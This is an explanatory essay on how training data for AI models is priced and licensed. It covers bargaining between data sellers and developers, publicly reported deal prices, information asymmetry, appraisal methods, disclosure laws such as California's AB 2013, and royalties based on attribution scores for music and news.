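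3. With both archives, the developer has $11 million in value and pays B $0.5 million, leaving $10.5 million before it pays A. That is $5.5 million more than it would have without A.
4. A and the developer split the $5.5 million, so A gets $2.75 million.

The archives are equally good and each has a Shapley value of $5.5 million, but A receives more than five times as much as B. Together they receive $3.25 million, which is less than the $5 million B would have received if A had never entered the market.

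Each newspaper therefore has a reason to sign first, before its rival makes it redundant. This may help explain why fourteen news and magazine publishers on a list compiled by Jia and colleagues made deals with OpenAI in 2024. The publishers may also have wanted a place in ChatGPT's answers, or simply the cash.

The developer gains what B loses when B's price falls, so the fall alone is not a loss to society. In Acemoglu's setting, people also lose privacy through sales they never agreed to. For newspapers, the comparable loss would come later, if the low price left B unable to afford reporters and fewer original reports appeared.

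### What the public deals show

Jia and colleagues collected 73 publicly reported data deals made between 2016 and 2025. The amount is undisclosed for 57 of them. The other 16 total $677.3 million, and News Corp's contract with OpenAI accounts for 37 percent of that. OpenAI is the buyer in 24 of the 73 deals, Google in 6 and Perplexity in 3, though 8 buyers are unnamed.

| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
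|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | $250 million over five years |
| Tempus (health data) | Undisclosed | $72.8 million |
| Taylor & Francis (academic publisher) | Undisclosed | $65 million |
| Reddit | Google | $60 million a year |
| Wiley (academic publisher) | A large technology company | $44 million |
| Shutterstock (images) | Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI | $25–50 million each |
| Axel Springer (news) | OpenAI | At least $20 million |
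| Freepik (images) | Undisclosed | $6 million |
| HarperCollins | Undisclosed | $2,500 per book |

The total is rough. It leaves out some money even from the disclosed deals, because it counts Reddit's annual fee only once and uses the bottom of each price range. But four of the 73 entries are court disputes, such as the one between the New York Times and OpenAI, and a few others are deals of unclear status. Jia and colleagues also warn that the list leans towards large, English-language and American agreements. It has no per-track price for music because none of its music deals has a public price.

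The prices are hard to compare. News Corp's contract averages $50 million a year, but outsiders can't tell how much of that pays for training, how much for displaying current articles in ChatGPT, and how much for not suing. Shutterstock's four contracts are easier to interpret. The company sold much the same kind of access to four buyers for at least $100 million in total, about four times the low-end price of a single contract. A seller whose data is not exclusive may gain more by finding another buyer than by bargaining harder with the first.

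Only six of the 73 deals mention sharing revenue with the people who made the work, and of those, only HarperCollins's has a public amount. Reddit valued its data licences at $203 million by early 2024, and none of that money went to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Platforms like Reddit rely on terms of service that users accept with a click, and several large ones have changed their terms to allow AI uses. The US Federal Trade Commission has warned that making such changes quietly could be unfair or deceptive.

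Some sellers have asked authors before licensing their work to AI developers. Cambridge University Press, for example, invited 20,000 authors to opt in. But a small website, a local newspaper in a minor language or an illustrator with a few hundred drawings is unlikely to appear on any list of deals, because developers usually scrape such work without paying or ignore it.

### Strong sellers and low values

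Buyers are not the stronger party in every market. Thomson Reuters was the stronger party in its dispute with the now-defunct Ross. It refused Ross a licence, and Ross paid a third party instead, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Owners of private health records or paywalled databases are also in a much better position than owners of public websites, because they can keep a developer from getting a copy. The publishers that ignored Meta's approaches in 2022 and 2023 were under little pressure to sell.

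Developers also take risks when they buy data. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70 percent lacked licence information, and more than half of the stated licences were wrong. A developer could pay a publisher for books and then find that the authors held the rights. It also has to guess how much, if anything, an archive will add to a model it has not yet trained.

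A low price may reflect low marginal value rather than weak bargaining power. A developer that already holds B's archive would have no good reason to pay more than $1 million for A's, whatever the balance of bargaining power. Judged by marginal value, some creators may even be overpaid. At HarperCollins's rate of $2,500 per book, the 200,000 books in the earlier example would cost $500 million and raise accuracy by 2.8 points, or about $180 million per point. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, which would have come to at most $500 per book for a collection of that size.

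Whether $180 million per point is too much depends on the developer. The *Kadrey* ruling cites Meta's estimate that generative AI would bring in $460 billion to $1.4 trillion over ten years. A company with that forecast could comfortably afford $500 million for books, but a start-up could not. Because the same licence can be a bargain for one buyer and a bad investment for another, a per-book price alone is weak evidence of whether authors are being exploited.

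Changes in the law can help separate the two explanations. If a ruling against copyright owners cuts the price of an archive from $2 million to $0.25 million while the archive's contribution to the model stays the same, marginal value cannot explain the drop. Comparing prices before and after the 2025 and 2026 rulings would be a good test, but it requires contracts for similar data with known prices, and the price is unknown for more than three quarters of the deals on the list.

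## What sellers do not know before a sale, and how a market could tell them

The bargaining examples so far assumed that both sides knew what an archive would add to the developer's profits. In practice the developer has a much better idea of this than the seller. It knows where its model is weak, what other data it holds, how its trials on similar material went and what it has paid other sellers. A seller can find out almost none of this, although all of it affects the price. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) describes this gap in knowledge, called *information asymmetry*, as "pervasive and systematic" in data markets.

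Sellers also know things about their data that buyers don't. A newspaper knows which articles came from an agency, which ones a language model drafted, and whether its freelancers ever signed over the right to license their work. Suppose half the archives on offer are worth 100 to a developer and half are worth 20. If the developer can't tell which are which, it will pay at most the average, 60. If licensing a good archive would lose its owner 70 in subscriptions, the owners of good archives won't sell, and only the archives worth 20 will remain. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the example of second-hand cars.

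A developer that has inspected all the data before a sale no longer needs to pay for it, a problem that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe as the verification paradox. The economist Kenneth Arrow identified this problem for information in general in 1962, and it is known as Arrow's paradox. *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing* (2020) describes the result as a deadlock, because neither party can learn how useful the data is before they agree on a deal.

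### What ignorance costs

Suppose an archive's value to a developer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The developer knows the value, but the seller knows only the range. Copying costs nothing, and the seller names a single price, p. The developer buys if the value is at least p, which has a probability of 1 − p/100, so the seller earns p(1 − p/100) on average. This is highest when p is 50. At that price, the seller makes a sale half the time, so it earns 25 on average. The other half of the time, the two sides miss a trade worth 25 on average, so the loss averaged over all cases is 12.5.

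If both sides could verify the value afterwards, the seller could ask for 50 percent of it instead and still earn 25 on average. The developer would always accept, so no trades would be lost, and the developer would keep an average of 25 instead of 12.5.

Better information before the sale also reduces the loss, but it changes who gets the money:

| What the seller knows when it names a price | Seller earns | Developer keeps | Value lost |
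|---|---|---|---|
| Only the range | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Whether the value is above or below 50 | 31.3 | 15.6 | 3.1 |
| Which tenth of the range the value is in | 45.3 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| The exact value | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the range, but it takes a 50 percent share | 25 | 25 | 0 |

In the second row, the seller charges 50 for the better archives and 25 for the others. Both sides gain, because the seller no longer loses most of the low-value sales by charging too much. As the information gets more precise, the seller can set its price just under the value, and the developer's gain disappears. A developer therefore has a reason to welcome a rough appraisal and resist an exact one. Even a rough appraisal needs checking, because a developer that could get a price of 25 by reporting a value below 50 would always do so.

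Knowing what its data is worth helps a seller only if it can name a price. If the developer makes the only offer, a seller with no other use for its archive gains nothing from knowing the value. The information is most useful to sellers that would lose little by refusing an offer.

### When both sides have secrets

The posted-price example gave the seller nothing to hide. Real sellers may know, and keep to themselves, how many subscribers a licence would cost them or how much a rival developer has offered for exclusive rights. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private information on both sides limits every possible way of bargaining. Their theorem applies when one buyer and one seller each know their own valuation, the two valuations are independent, and their ranges overlap, so that nobody can be sure in advance whether a sale is worthwhile. No procedure can then do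 all of the following:

- complete every sale in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's, and no others;
- give neither side a reason to misreport its value;
- leave both sides willing to take part;
- run without money from outside.

Suppose the archive is worth 80 to the developer and licensing it would cost the seller 30 in lost business. A platform can remove the developer's incentive to misreport its value by charging it the 30 the seller reports, since the developer's own report then doesn't affect what it pays. To remove the seller's incentive to misreport, the platform must likewise pay the seller the 80 the developer reports, which leaves the platform 50 short. It could try to recover the money through entry fees, but fees high enough to do so would drive away traders who expect to gain little.

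If the developer's value and the seller's value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a sale is worthwhile half the time. The best procedure that breaks even completes a sale only when the developer's value is at least 25 above the seller's, which happens 28 percent of the time. The average gain falls by only 16 percent, from 16.7 to 14.1, because the missing sales are the ones with the smallest gains.

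The theorem therefore rules out only a perfect data market, and only when nobody can check what either side says. Trustworthy evidence about the archive's value would relax that condition, and an outside subsidy could cover the shortfall. But the theorem also assumes that each side knows what the archive is worth to it. A developer that can't inspect the archive doesn't know this, so Akerlof's problem arises as well.

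### An auction for accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues start from the observation that buyers can't sensibly bid on datasets they have never used. Their example is a logistics company that wants to forecast demand for its stock. It has no idea which shops' footfall records would help, but it does know what a bad forecast costs. In their auction, it bids on accuracy instead:

1. The marketplace sets a price per unit of accuracy before the buyer arrives.
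2. The buyer submits its prediction task, including test data, and bids what a unit of accuracy is worth to it.
3. If the bid is at least the price, the marketplace uses the sellers' complete data. If the bid is lower, it degrades the data by adding noise or leaving records out, and a lower bid means more damage.
4. The marketplace trains a model on this data, measures the gain in accuracy and charges the buyer.
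5. It divides the money among the sellers, with the penalty for similar data that is meant to discourage copying, and adjusts the price for the next buyer.

The payment rule comes from earlier work by Myerson. If G(b) is the accuracy a buyer gains by bidding b, it pays:

b × G(b) − ∫₀ᵇ G(z) dz

Suppose the complete data adds 10 points of accuracy, withholding some of it reduces the gain in proportion, and the price is $100,000 per point.

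| What a point is worth to the developer | Bid per point | Points gained | Payment | Developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | 10 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | 6 | $180,000 | $420,000 |
| $60,000 | $60,000 | 6 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| $60,000 | $100,000 | 10 | $500,000 | $100,000 |

Each developer does best by bidding what a point is worth to it. The sellers don't need to know anything about the developer's business, since they only supply files and collect their shares. But the auction causes a loss similar to that of a posted price. The developer that values a point at $60,000 goes without four points worth $240,000 to it, although giving it the complete data would have cost nobody anything.

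The guarantee covers only the buyer's bid, because Agarwal and colleagues assume that buyers do not alter their prediction task. A developer could pay less for the same model by submitting a test on which the data seemed to help very little. Their buyers also receive predictions without seeing the data, which avoids Arrow's paradox for a demand forecast. But a language model developer wants the trained weights, so it would have to let the marketplace train the model to keep the data hidden.

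Calculating the payment also requires knowing the accuracy at every bid below the actual one, which in practice means training on several degraded versions of the data for each buyer. This takes little computing for a forecasting model, but for a large language model the marketplace's commission would have to cover a great deal of it. The pricing method is designed for a long stream of buyers. Over many sales, its average revenue approaches what the best single fixed price would have earned, but a market with a handful of large developers may never have enough sales for that to happen. Agarwal and colleagues also leave exclusivity out of their model.

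### Trying the data before buying it

Jia and colleagues propose a "sandbox" that would run small trials on samples of many datasets, extrapolate the results to the full model and dataset, and give every bidder the same estimates. They have not built it. The estimates would have the weaknesses of any small trial, and someone would have to pay to test what could be millions of datasets. Jia and colleagues also ask how a dataset's profile could attract buyers without revealing so much that they no longer need the data, which is a case of Arrow's paradox.

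Sellers in existing marketplaces often share a small sample for free. *Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces* (2022) trains a predictor on such samples to estimate what the whole dataset would contribute. The estimate is unreliable if the sample is unrepresentative, and a seller that chooses its own sample will pick good records. A random sample is safer but can still mislead. *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the odds for a buyer who tests a finished model before paying for it, and the same arithmetic applies to records in an archive. Suppose a seller promises that 90 percent of its records are accurate, and the developer checks 20 at random and accepts the archive if at least 17 are correct. An archive that is 90 percent accurate passes 87 percent of the time, but one that is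 only 70 percent accurate still passes 11 percent of the time.

In their analysis, sellers sometimes cheat, less often when checks are accurate and more often when they are expensive. Affordable checks leave both buyer and seller better off, as the rough appraisal did in the posted-price example. If that carries over from models to data, honest sellers should be willing to share the cost of inspection.

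Cryptography lets the two sides run the trial without showing anyone the data. In *secure multi-party computation*, each side splits its secrets into random-looking pieces, the computers work on the pieces, and only the final answer becomes readable. *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing* used this to calculate influence scores rather than train a model, because training under encryption takes far too long. *SecDVA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious version so far. The seller enters its dataset, and the developer enters its model and test data. The trading platform prepares random numbers for them in advance, and learns nothing as long as it doesn't collude with either. The program then estimates, without training the model, how the data would shift its weights, and reveals only the appraisal.

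The seller must first commit to its dataset with a kind of digital seal, so it can't have one dataset appraised and deliver another. Checking the seal on a 32-megabyte dataset took about two milliseconds, compared with two minutes for an earlier method.

In 18 tests without encryption, the appraisals' correlations with a reference measure of the data's value ranged from 0.83 to 0.97, while those of the single-run Shapley method ranged from −0.61 to 0.90. These results are limited evidence, because each correlation covers only five or six image datasets and the reference measures how well learning transfers between tasks, not the gain from training on the data.

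Under encryption, the main calculation took 8,572 seconds (about 2.4 hours) and sent 6,674 gigabytes between the parties. It used only the last attention layer of ViT-Tiny, an image classifier with fewer than 6 million weights. The test simulated a very fast local network. Sending that much data over an ordinary one-gigabit connection would take about 15 hours. The method is far from practical for appraising a book archive for a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

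Running the developer's program on the seller's machines, or inside a sealed section of a chip, takes much less computing, though both sides then have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Wagh and colleagues, most of them at the privacy software organisation OpenMined, have a working system for sending programs to the data. Four outside researchers used it to audit the recommendations of LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion, analysing more than 80 million data points without seeing the raw records. This was an audit rather than an appraisal, but it shows that large companies will run outsiders' code on private data under the right controls.

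*Private, Augmentation-Robust and Task-Agnostic Data Valuation Approach for Data Marketplace* (2024) values data without using the developer's model. Each seller processes its data in a prescribed way and sends the result to the developer, who uses it to calculate how different the data is from what the developer already has. This helps the developer avoid buying near-copies, but different data isn't necessarily useful. For example, an archive full of scanning errors would look very different from clean text.

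Most of these methods solve the developer's problem of not knowing what is in the archive, but they help the seller only if the seller also sees the result. An appraisal that only the developer sees would make the asymmetry worse, because the developer would know the value exactly while the seller still knew only the range. If both see the appraisal, the developer has a reason to submit a weak model or a test that understates the data's value. Encryption can show that the developer's inputs stayed the same throughout the calculation, but not that they represent what the developer wants the data for. A neutral appraiser with its own standard models and public tests would prevent this, though its answer would be less relevant.

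### Showing sellers the valuations

*Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a market that shares data valuations with both sellers and developers. A platform estimates how much each dataset would improve each developer's model. Sellers see these estimates and the developers' budgets, then post prices. Each developer then buys the combination of datasets that gives it the most value after costs.

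A developer will pay at most the value a new dataset adds or the money left in its budget, whichever is smaller. Zhang and colleagues prove that a seller's best price always equals one developer's maximum. If one developer would pay up to 100 and another up to 60, the seller does best by charging 60 and selling to both. If the second would pay only 40, the seller does best by charging 100 and selling only to the first. So even a seller with full information can still turn away worthwhile sales if it has to charge everyone the same price.

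They tested the valuations by buying training examples in mathematics, medicine and physical reasoning for three small language models, with 410 million to about a billion weights. Buying 2,000 or 4,000 examples by influence score, or by the keyword formula BM25, generally produced better models than treating all examples as equally valuable. The examples bought by influence score also cost less than those bought by BM25.

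A second experiment simulated a market with two developers, one rich and one poor, and ten sellers over 100 rounds. Prices below the "fair" level saved the developers money at first, but sellers gradually left until there was almost nothing to buy. Under Fairshare pricing, sellers stayed, and the rich developer ended up with more value than under any other pricing rule. The poor developer did worse at the start but caught up later.

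That outcome follows largely from how the simulation treats underpaid sellers. A seller that receives 90 percent of the fair price has a 90 percent chance of staying for the next round, so after 44 rounds its chance of remaining is about 1 percent. In the underlying theory, the fair price is the most the developer is willing and able to pay. The simulation therefore treats a seller as underpaid even at nine tenths of that maximum, which would be a very good price in most markets.

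The proof that developers benefit from paying this price also assumes that their budgets are smaller than the data's value, because their entire gain is the difference between the two. A company that could afford the full value would gain nothing by paying it, and the proof doesn't cover that case. The largest AI developers are probably more like that company than like the cash-strapped buyers in the theory.

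Zhang and colleagues consider people who write and label new examples for AI companies, and who can credibly threaten to leave. That threat is weaker for a publisher whose archive already exists, and weaker still if the developer has scraped a copy. Their model also assumes that everyone has complete and correct information, so it does not explain why a developer would report a valuation truthfully when a lower one would reduce what it pays. Zhang and colleagues suggest studying incomplete information in later work.

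### Reporting prices

A seller that can't learn what its archive is worth could still learn what similar archives sold for if more prices were public. Few of the deals that Jia and colleagues found have a public price. A reporting agency could collect contracts in confidence and publish price ranges, as the US Department of Agriculture does with the prices that large meat packers pay for livestock. The agency could ask both parties to a contract for the price and investigate any mismatch, which would make lying about a price much harder than lying about a valuation. Subscriptions or a small levy on each deal could fund the agency.

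The reports would need to include more than a dollar figure. A price for ten years of news articles means little unless the reader knows the number of words, the length of the licence, whether it is exclusive and whether it also covers retrieval. With so few large deals, that much detail could identify the parties.

Publishing prices can also weaken competition. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices charged by individual concrete manufacturers to encourage competition. Prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, and economists who studied the case concluded that the figures had probably helped the few manufacturers avoid undercutting one another. In a data market the few large firms are the buyers, so developers could use the reports to avoid outbidding one another. Publishing averages after a delay would reduce that risk but would also make the figures less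 useful to a seller in the middle of negotiations.

In a *most-favoured* clause, the developer promises a seller that if it later gives a similar seller better terms, the first seller will get them too. This protects a publisher that signs early without knowing the going rate, but it also makes the developer bargain harder with everyone who comes later. Suppose 20 publishers have such clauses and receive $1 million each, and another archive would add $5 million to the developer's profits. Splitting that gain equally would give the archive's owner $2.5 million, but the developer would then owe the other 20 publishers an extra $30 million. It can offer the owner at most about $1.19 million without losing money. The clause also needs an auditor, because a developer could keep another publisher's licence fee low and give it extra payment as free software or advertising.

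### Disclosure laws

Lawmakers have concentrated on the more basic question of whose data the developer used. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template covers the main public datasets and the website domains the developer scraped the most content from. For licensed data, developers must say whether they have agreements with rights holders and what types of content these cover, but do not have to say what they paid. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

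California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that developers must disclose information on 12 topics. These include the sources or owners of their datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they include copyrighted material. The law applies to systems released since 2022, including free ones. It doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, so an illustrator might learn which dataset to check but not whether her drawings were in it. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, and the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

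In their first summaries, OpenAI and Anthropic described their training data only in general terms and gave no details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic text. Other developers will probably do the same, since many had been waiting to see what the leading companies published, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). A summary this general can be accurate without helping a seller prepare for a negotiation.

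Elon Musk's xAI sued instead. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company's complaint calls training datasets trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also argues that the law unconstitutionally compels speech. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to block enforcement in March 2026, finding that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had published no decision by November 28, so the duty to disclose remained in force. In a legal commentary on the case, Sokhansanj calls AB 2013 modest on its face but expects developers to reuse xAI's constitutional arguments against stronger laws.

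Stronger proposals have moved slowly. AB 412, another California transparency bill, stalled in July 2025 and became a two-year bill. Mullin (2025), in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, welcomed the delay, arguing that the bill threatened small developers. In Congress, Senator Peter Welch reintroduced the TRAIN Act in 2025. It would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether a developer had trained on their work.

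Learning that a developer used its archive mainly helps an owner sue or threaten to sue. But disclosure could also help the owner set a price, by showing what else the developer holds. In the example of the two newspapers, A's archive is worth $10 million to a developer without B's and $1 million to a developer that already has it. If A thinks the two cases are equally likely, it does best to ask for $10 million, which gets a sale half the time and earns $5 million on average. If the developer had to disclose whether it held B's archive, A could also sell to a developer that did, for $1 million, and its average income would rise to $5.5 million.

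For that to work, the disclosure would have to name B's archive, and xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. A developer's trial results would reveal more to rivals, because they show which data is worth buying. Neither the EU template nor AB 2013 requires developers to publish these results.

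## Fixed fees, royalties and payment per use when attribution is noisy

A developer can pay a seller a fixed fee in advance, a royalty that varies with an attribution score, or a charge each time its product visibly uses the seller's work. With a fixed fee, the developer bears the loss if the data proves useless and keeps the gain if it proves valuable. A royalty shifts some of that risk to the seller and also exposes the seller to any errors in the score. A charge per use is based on events the developer can log, but it doesn't cover what the model learned from the work in training.

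### When a royalty is worth the risk

*What's a Credit Worth?* models the choice between a fee and a royalty for a company that runs a music generator. In each billing period, the company pays a seller:

payment = f + ρâπ

Here f is the fixed fee, π is the company's revenue, â is the attribution score of the seller's catalogue and ρ is the royalty rate. If the company has $10 million in revenue and 1 percent of that revenue is attributed to the catalogue, a 10 percent royalty pays the seller $10,000.

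The score is only an estimate of the catalogue's true contribution, a*. The model measures its quality by its *informativeness*:

I = Cov(â, a*) / Var(â)

I is the slope of the line that best predicts the true contribution from the score. If I is 0.2 and a score is 10 points above average, the line predicts a true contribution only 2 points above its average. When the score is the true contribution plus independent noise, I lies between 0 and 1. The noise then has four times the variance of the true contribution if I is 0.2, and a ninth of it if I is 0.9.

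The first result is that a company that cares only about profit should pay no royalty. Suppose a seller would accept a guaranteed $100,000 a year. If a royalty averaging $45,000 replaced part of that, the seller's income would vary from year to year, and the seller might want an extra $5,000 on average to accept the risk. The company would then pay $105,000 on average. Halving the royalty rate would cut the extra cost to $1,250, because the cost of risk in the model grows with the square of the rate, and dropping the royalty would eliminate it. Perfect attribution wouldn't change this result, because the royalty would still vary with the data's true contribution and the company's revenue.

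A royalty therefore needs some further aim. The one in the model is that pay should move with contribution, which a company, an auditor or a regulator might value for its own sake. The benefit is ρ times the covariance between attributed and true value, and the cost is α/2 times ρ² times the variance of attributed value, where α is the seller's aversion to risk. The best rate is:

ρ* = I/α

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The table applies this to the same seller with α = 2, assuming that attributed revenue averages $100,000 a year.

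| Informativeness | Royalty rate | Average royalty | Fixed fee, before any extra for risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| 0.9 | 45% | $45,000 | $55,000 |
| 1 | 50% | $50,000 | $50,000 |

These rates are more useful for comparing sellers than for setting a royalty. The formula gives a weight of one to the benefit of matching pay to contribution, and a regulator that chose a weight of two would double every rate below the maximum. The value of α is also an assumption, since no one surveyed musicians about how much they dislike risk.

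### How informative the scores are

To measure informativeness, the researchers needed to know each artist's true contribution. They fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, a publicly available audio generator, on 475 tracks by 22 artists, then repeated the fine-tuning 22 times, leaving out all of a different artist's tracks each time. They defined an artist's true contribution to a generated clip as how much worse the model fine-tuned without that artist predicted the clip. For 200 clips, they compared these contributions with scores from EK-FAC and from D-TRAK, a relative of TRAK.

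| | EK-FAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the true contributions | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Median size of the scores relative to the true contributions | 7,966 times | 5.25 times |
| Catalogues whose scores moved the wrong way | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Catalogues for which the signal was stronger than the noise | 0 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

The two methods do equally badly on rank correlation, where zero would mean no relation at all. But a typical EK-FAC score is about 1,500 times as large as a typical D-TRAK score, so a contract that multiplied the score by revenue would pay very different amounts under the two methods. The scale also varies from one catalogue to another, so dividing a fixed pool in proportion to the scores would not remove the problem. The company could correct each catalogue's scale, but to estimate the correction it would have to retrain the model without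 that catalogue, which is the expense that attribution is supposed to avoid.

A seller whose attribution scores fall as its contribution rises earns more from the clips to which it contributed less. This happened under EK-FAC to a catalogue of 31 classical tracks, the most consistent in genre of the 22 catalogues. Under D-TRAK, only one catalogue, apparently the same one, had scores precise enough for a royalty, and only if the seller's α was 1 or less. At α = 2, the benchmark favours fixed fees for all 22 sellers. The median signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.05, which gives a royalty rate of 2.4 percent.

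The second experiment used melodies and chords by 100 artists, written as notes instead of recorded sound, and 500 outputs per model. LoGra did clearly better than TRAK, but neither was precise enough to set royalties for a single artist, and the two methods' scores differed in scale by a factor of about ten trillion. For the audio model, the paper estimates that closing half the gap between no attribution and perfect attribution would take a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times higher.

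The measurements of true contribution may be noisy, which would make the attribution methods look worse than they are. Leaving an artist out of training worsened the prediction of the clips in 97.6 percent of cases. But the full model had generated those clips, so even a second model trained on all the same music might have predicted them slightly less well. The researchers trained only one model without each artist, so they couldn't separate the effect of removing the artist from the effect of retraining. For most of the audio catalogues, the correlation between attribution score and true contribution is also so uncertain that it could be zero.

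*Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion, although four researchers worked on both papers. It found that attribution scores for music models correlated reasonably well with the results of retraining on subsets of the data. The findings may differ partly because the studies removed different data. For a contract that covers a whole catalogue, removing that catalogue is the more relevant test.

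### What a fixed fee leaves out

The main argument for royalties is that the seller shares in the buyer's growth, which is why Deng and colleagues prefer them to one-off licences. If a seller receives a fixed $100,000 a year from a company with $10 million in annual revenue, and that revenue grows to $50 million, the seller's share falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent.

A fixed fee also depends on forecasts that the developer is better placed to make. A royalty based on attribution only partly solves this problem. The model assumes that both sides can learn how informative the scores are, but checking the scores requires access to the developer's AI model. If sellers overestimate the accuracy of their scores, they put in too much effort and the developer profits from it.

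However, a seller can share in growth without attribution. The contract could pay an agreed 1 percent of revenue, or $500,000 on revenue of $50 million. The two sides would still have to bargain over the percentage, and the seller would still bear the risk of poor sales. But accountants can audit revenue more reliably than anyone can yet audit a catalogue's influence on a model. *What's a Credit Worth?* doesn't consider this kind of contract, so its results count against royalties based on noisy scores but not against a plain share of revenue.

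The company has a better reason to pay by score when it is buying new work, because a musician on a fixed fee gains nothing from making the next recording more useful. In an appendix to the paper, sellers choose how hard to work, and the best royalty rises to about 98 percent with illustrative figures, compared with at most 38 percent under the original formula. The calculation assumes that the scores are right on average, and noisier scores would lower the rate. If harder work lowered the scores, it would also lower the seller's pay. The argument does not apply to an archive that already exists.

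It is unclear who would pay for better attribution. The paper finds that when companies compete for exclusive licences, one with inferior attribution gains nothing from improving it until its attribution surpasses the leader's. That result assumes that companies compete partly on how closely pay matches contribution. The paper's first result implies that a company interested only in profit would have no reason to invest in attribution for royalties.

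### Attribution royalties in music and elsewhere

Existing music services avoid this problem because they pay for recordings they can identify. Spotify pools its revenue and pays rights holders according to their share of all streams. YouTube's Content ID compares the sound in uploaded videos with fingerprints of known recordings, and lets the owner of a matching recording collect revenue from the video. But an AI-generated song may not contain any existing recording that could be matched.

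Deng and colleagues propose a "Generative Content ID" that would pay the owners of the training tracks that influenced a generated song. They tested whether similarity to the song could stand in for influence. Similarity identified the most influential tracks but agreed poorly with influence overall, so a service that pays by similarity would miss many of the tracks that helped train the model. In their simulations, the rule for converting scores into payments also strongly affected how much of the income went to a few creators.

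Some licences already depend on attribution. In September 2025, STIM, which collects royalties for Swedish songwriters, launched a licence that requires AI music companies to use outside attribution software. Songfox, a start-up whose users generate songs, was the first company to take it. In news publishing, Digiday reports that the AI company Bria has built an attribution model for a deal with the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, under which payment depends on how often a publisher's content is used in AI responses.

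ProRata, another company that promises publishers a share of revenue from AI answers, has a deal with the same group. But Rob Kelly, who keeps a list of AI licensing deals, said in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that, as far as he knew, ProRata had not yet paid its publishers as of September 2026.

### Charging for each use

The operator of an AI product can log each lookup of a page, how much of the page the product displayed, and whether it named the publisher. A contract can set a price for any of these. It could also set a fee for each crawl, when a program copies the page, whether or not any answer later uses it. None of this requires estimating how the page affected the model's weights.

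Large companies have begun to pay this way. Reach, publisher of the *Mirror* and the *Express*, signed a usage-based deal with Amazon in 2026 that covers the Nova model and Alexa assistant, according to Press Gazette. Google has been quietly expanding a "pay-per-value" scheme, which has met with some scepticism, according to *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026).

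Training has meanwhile become less prominent in licensing deals. By Kelly's count, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included it, and by September 2026 it was the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 percent. The comparison probably exaggerates the change, because a deal can include training without emphasising it, and Kelly doesn't think training deals are finished. Still, the decline makes sense, because a developer that expects courts to let it train on scraped pages has little reason to buy a training licence, but will keep needing current news for its product.

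In some deals, the data supplier benefits from what users do after reading an answer. Yelp's agreement with OpenAI includes a button for requesting a quote, so a question about plumbers can bring Yelp a potential customer. Neither company needs to know how much Yelp's reviews improved the answer.

### The licence Yahoo took

The broadest usage-based licence so far began on November 12, 2026, when the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) launched with Yahoo as its first commercial licensee. The ILC, formerly the RSL Collective, is a nonprofit run by publishers. It includes more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms, according to its launch announcement, quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026).

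Yahoo pays one fee to use the members' content in Scout, its AI search engine. The amount is secret, but the ILC's co-founder Doug Leeds told Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, that it depends on revenue. The percentage rises as revenue grows, which Leeds says will let new companies enter the market. He had earlier told Digiday that the terms would probably also include minimum thresholds. A guaranteed minimum would work like a fixed fee, protecting publishers if the product failed.

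The ILC then divides the money according to how Scout uses each publisher's work. The rules take into account whether the product retrieves the content, grounds an answer in it or displays it, and whether it credits the publisher, according to a passage of Guaglione's article quoted in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026). A publisher might earn less for an article used to check a fact than the Associated Press would for detailed election results displayed with a credit.

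The ILC still has to decide how much less, and that decision can shift a lot of money between publishers. Suppose a fact-check earns one point and a credited display earns five. If publisher A supplies 10,000 fact-checks and publisher B supplies 4,000 displays, A earns a third of the points. If the ILC raised a fact-check to two points, A would earn half. These weights are as open to dispute as the settings of an attribution method, but publishers can at least understand them and vote on them.

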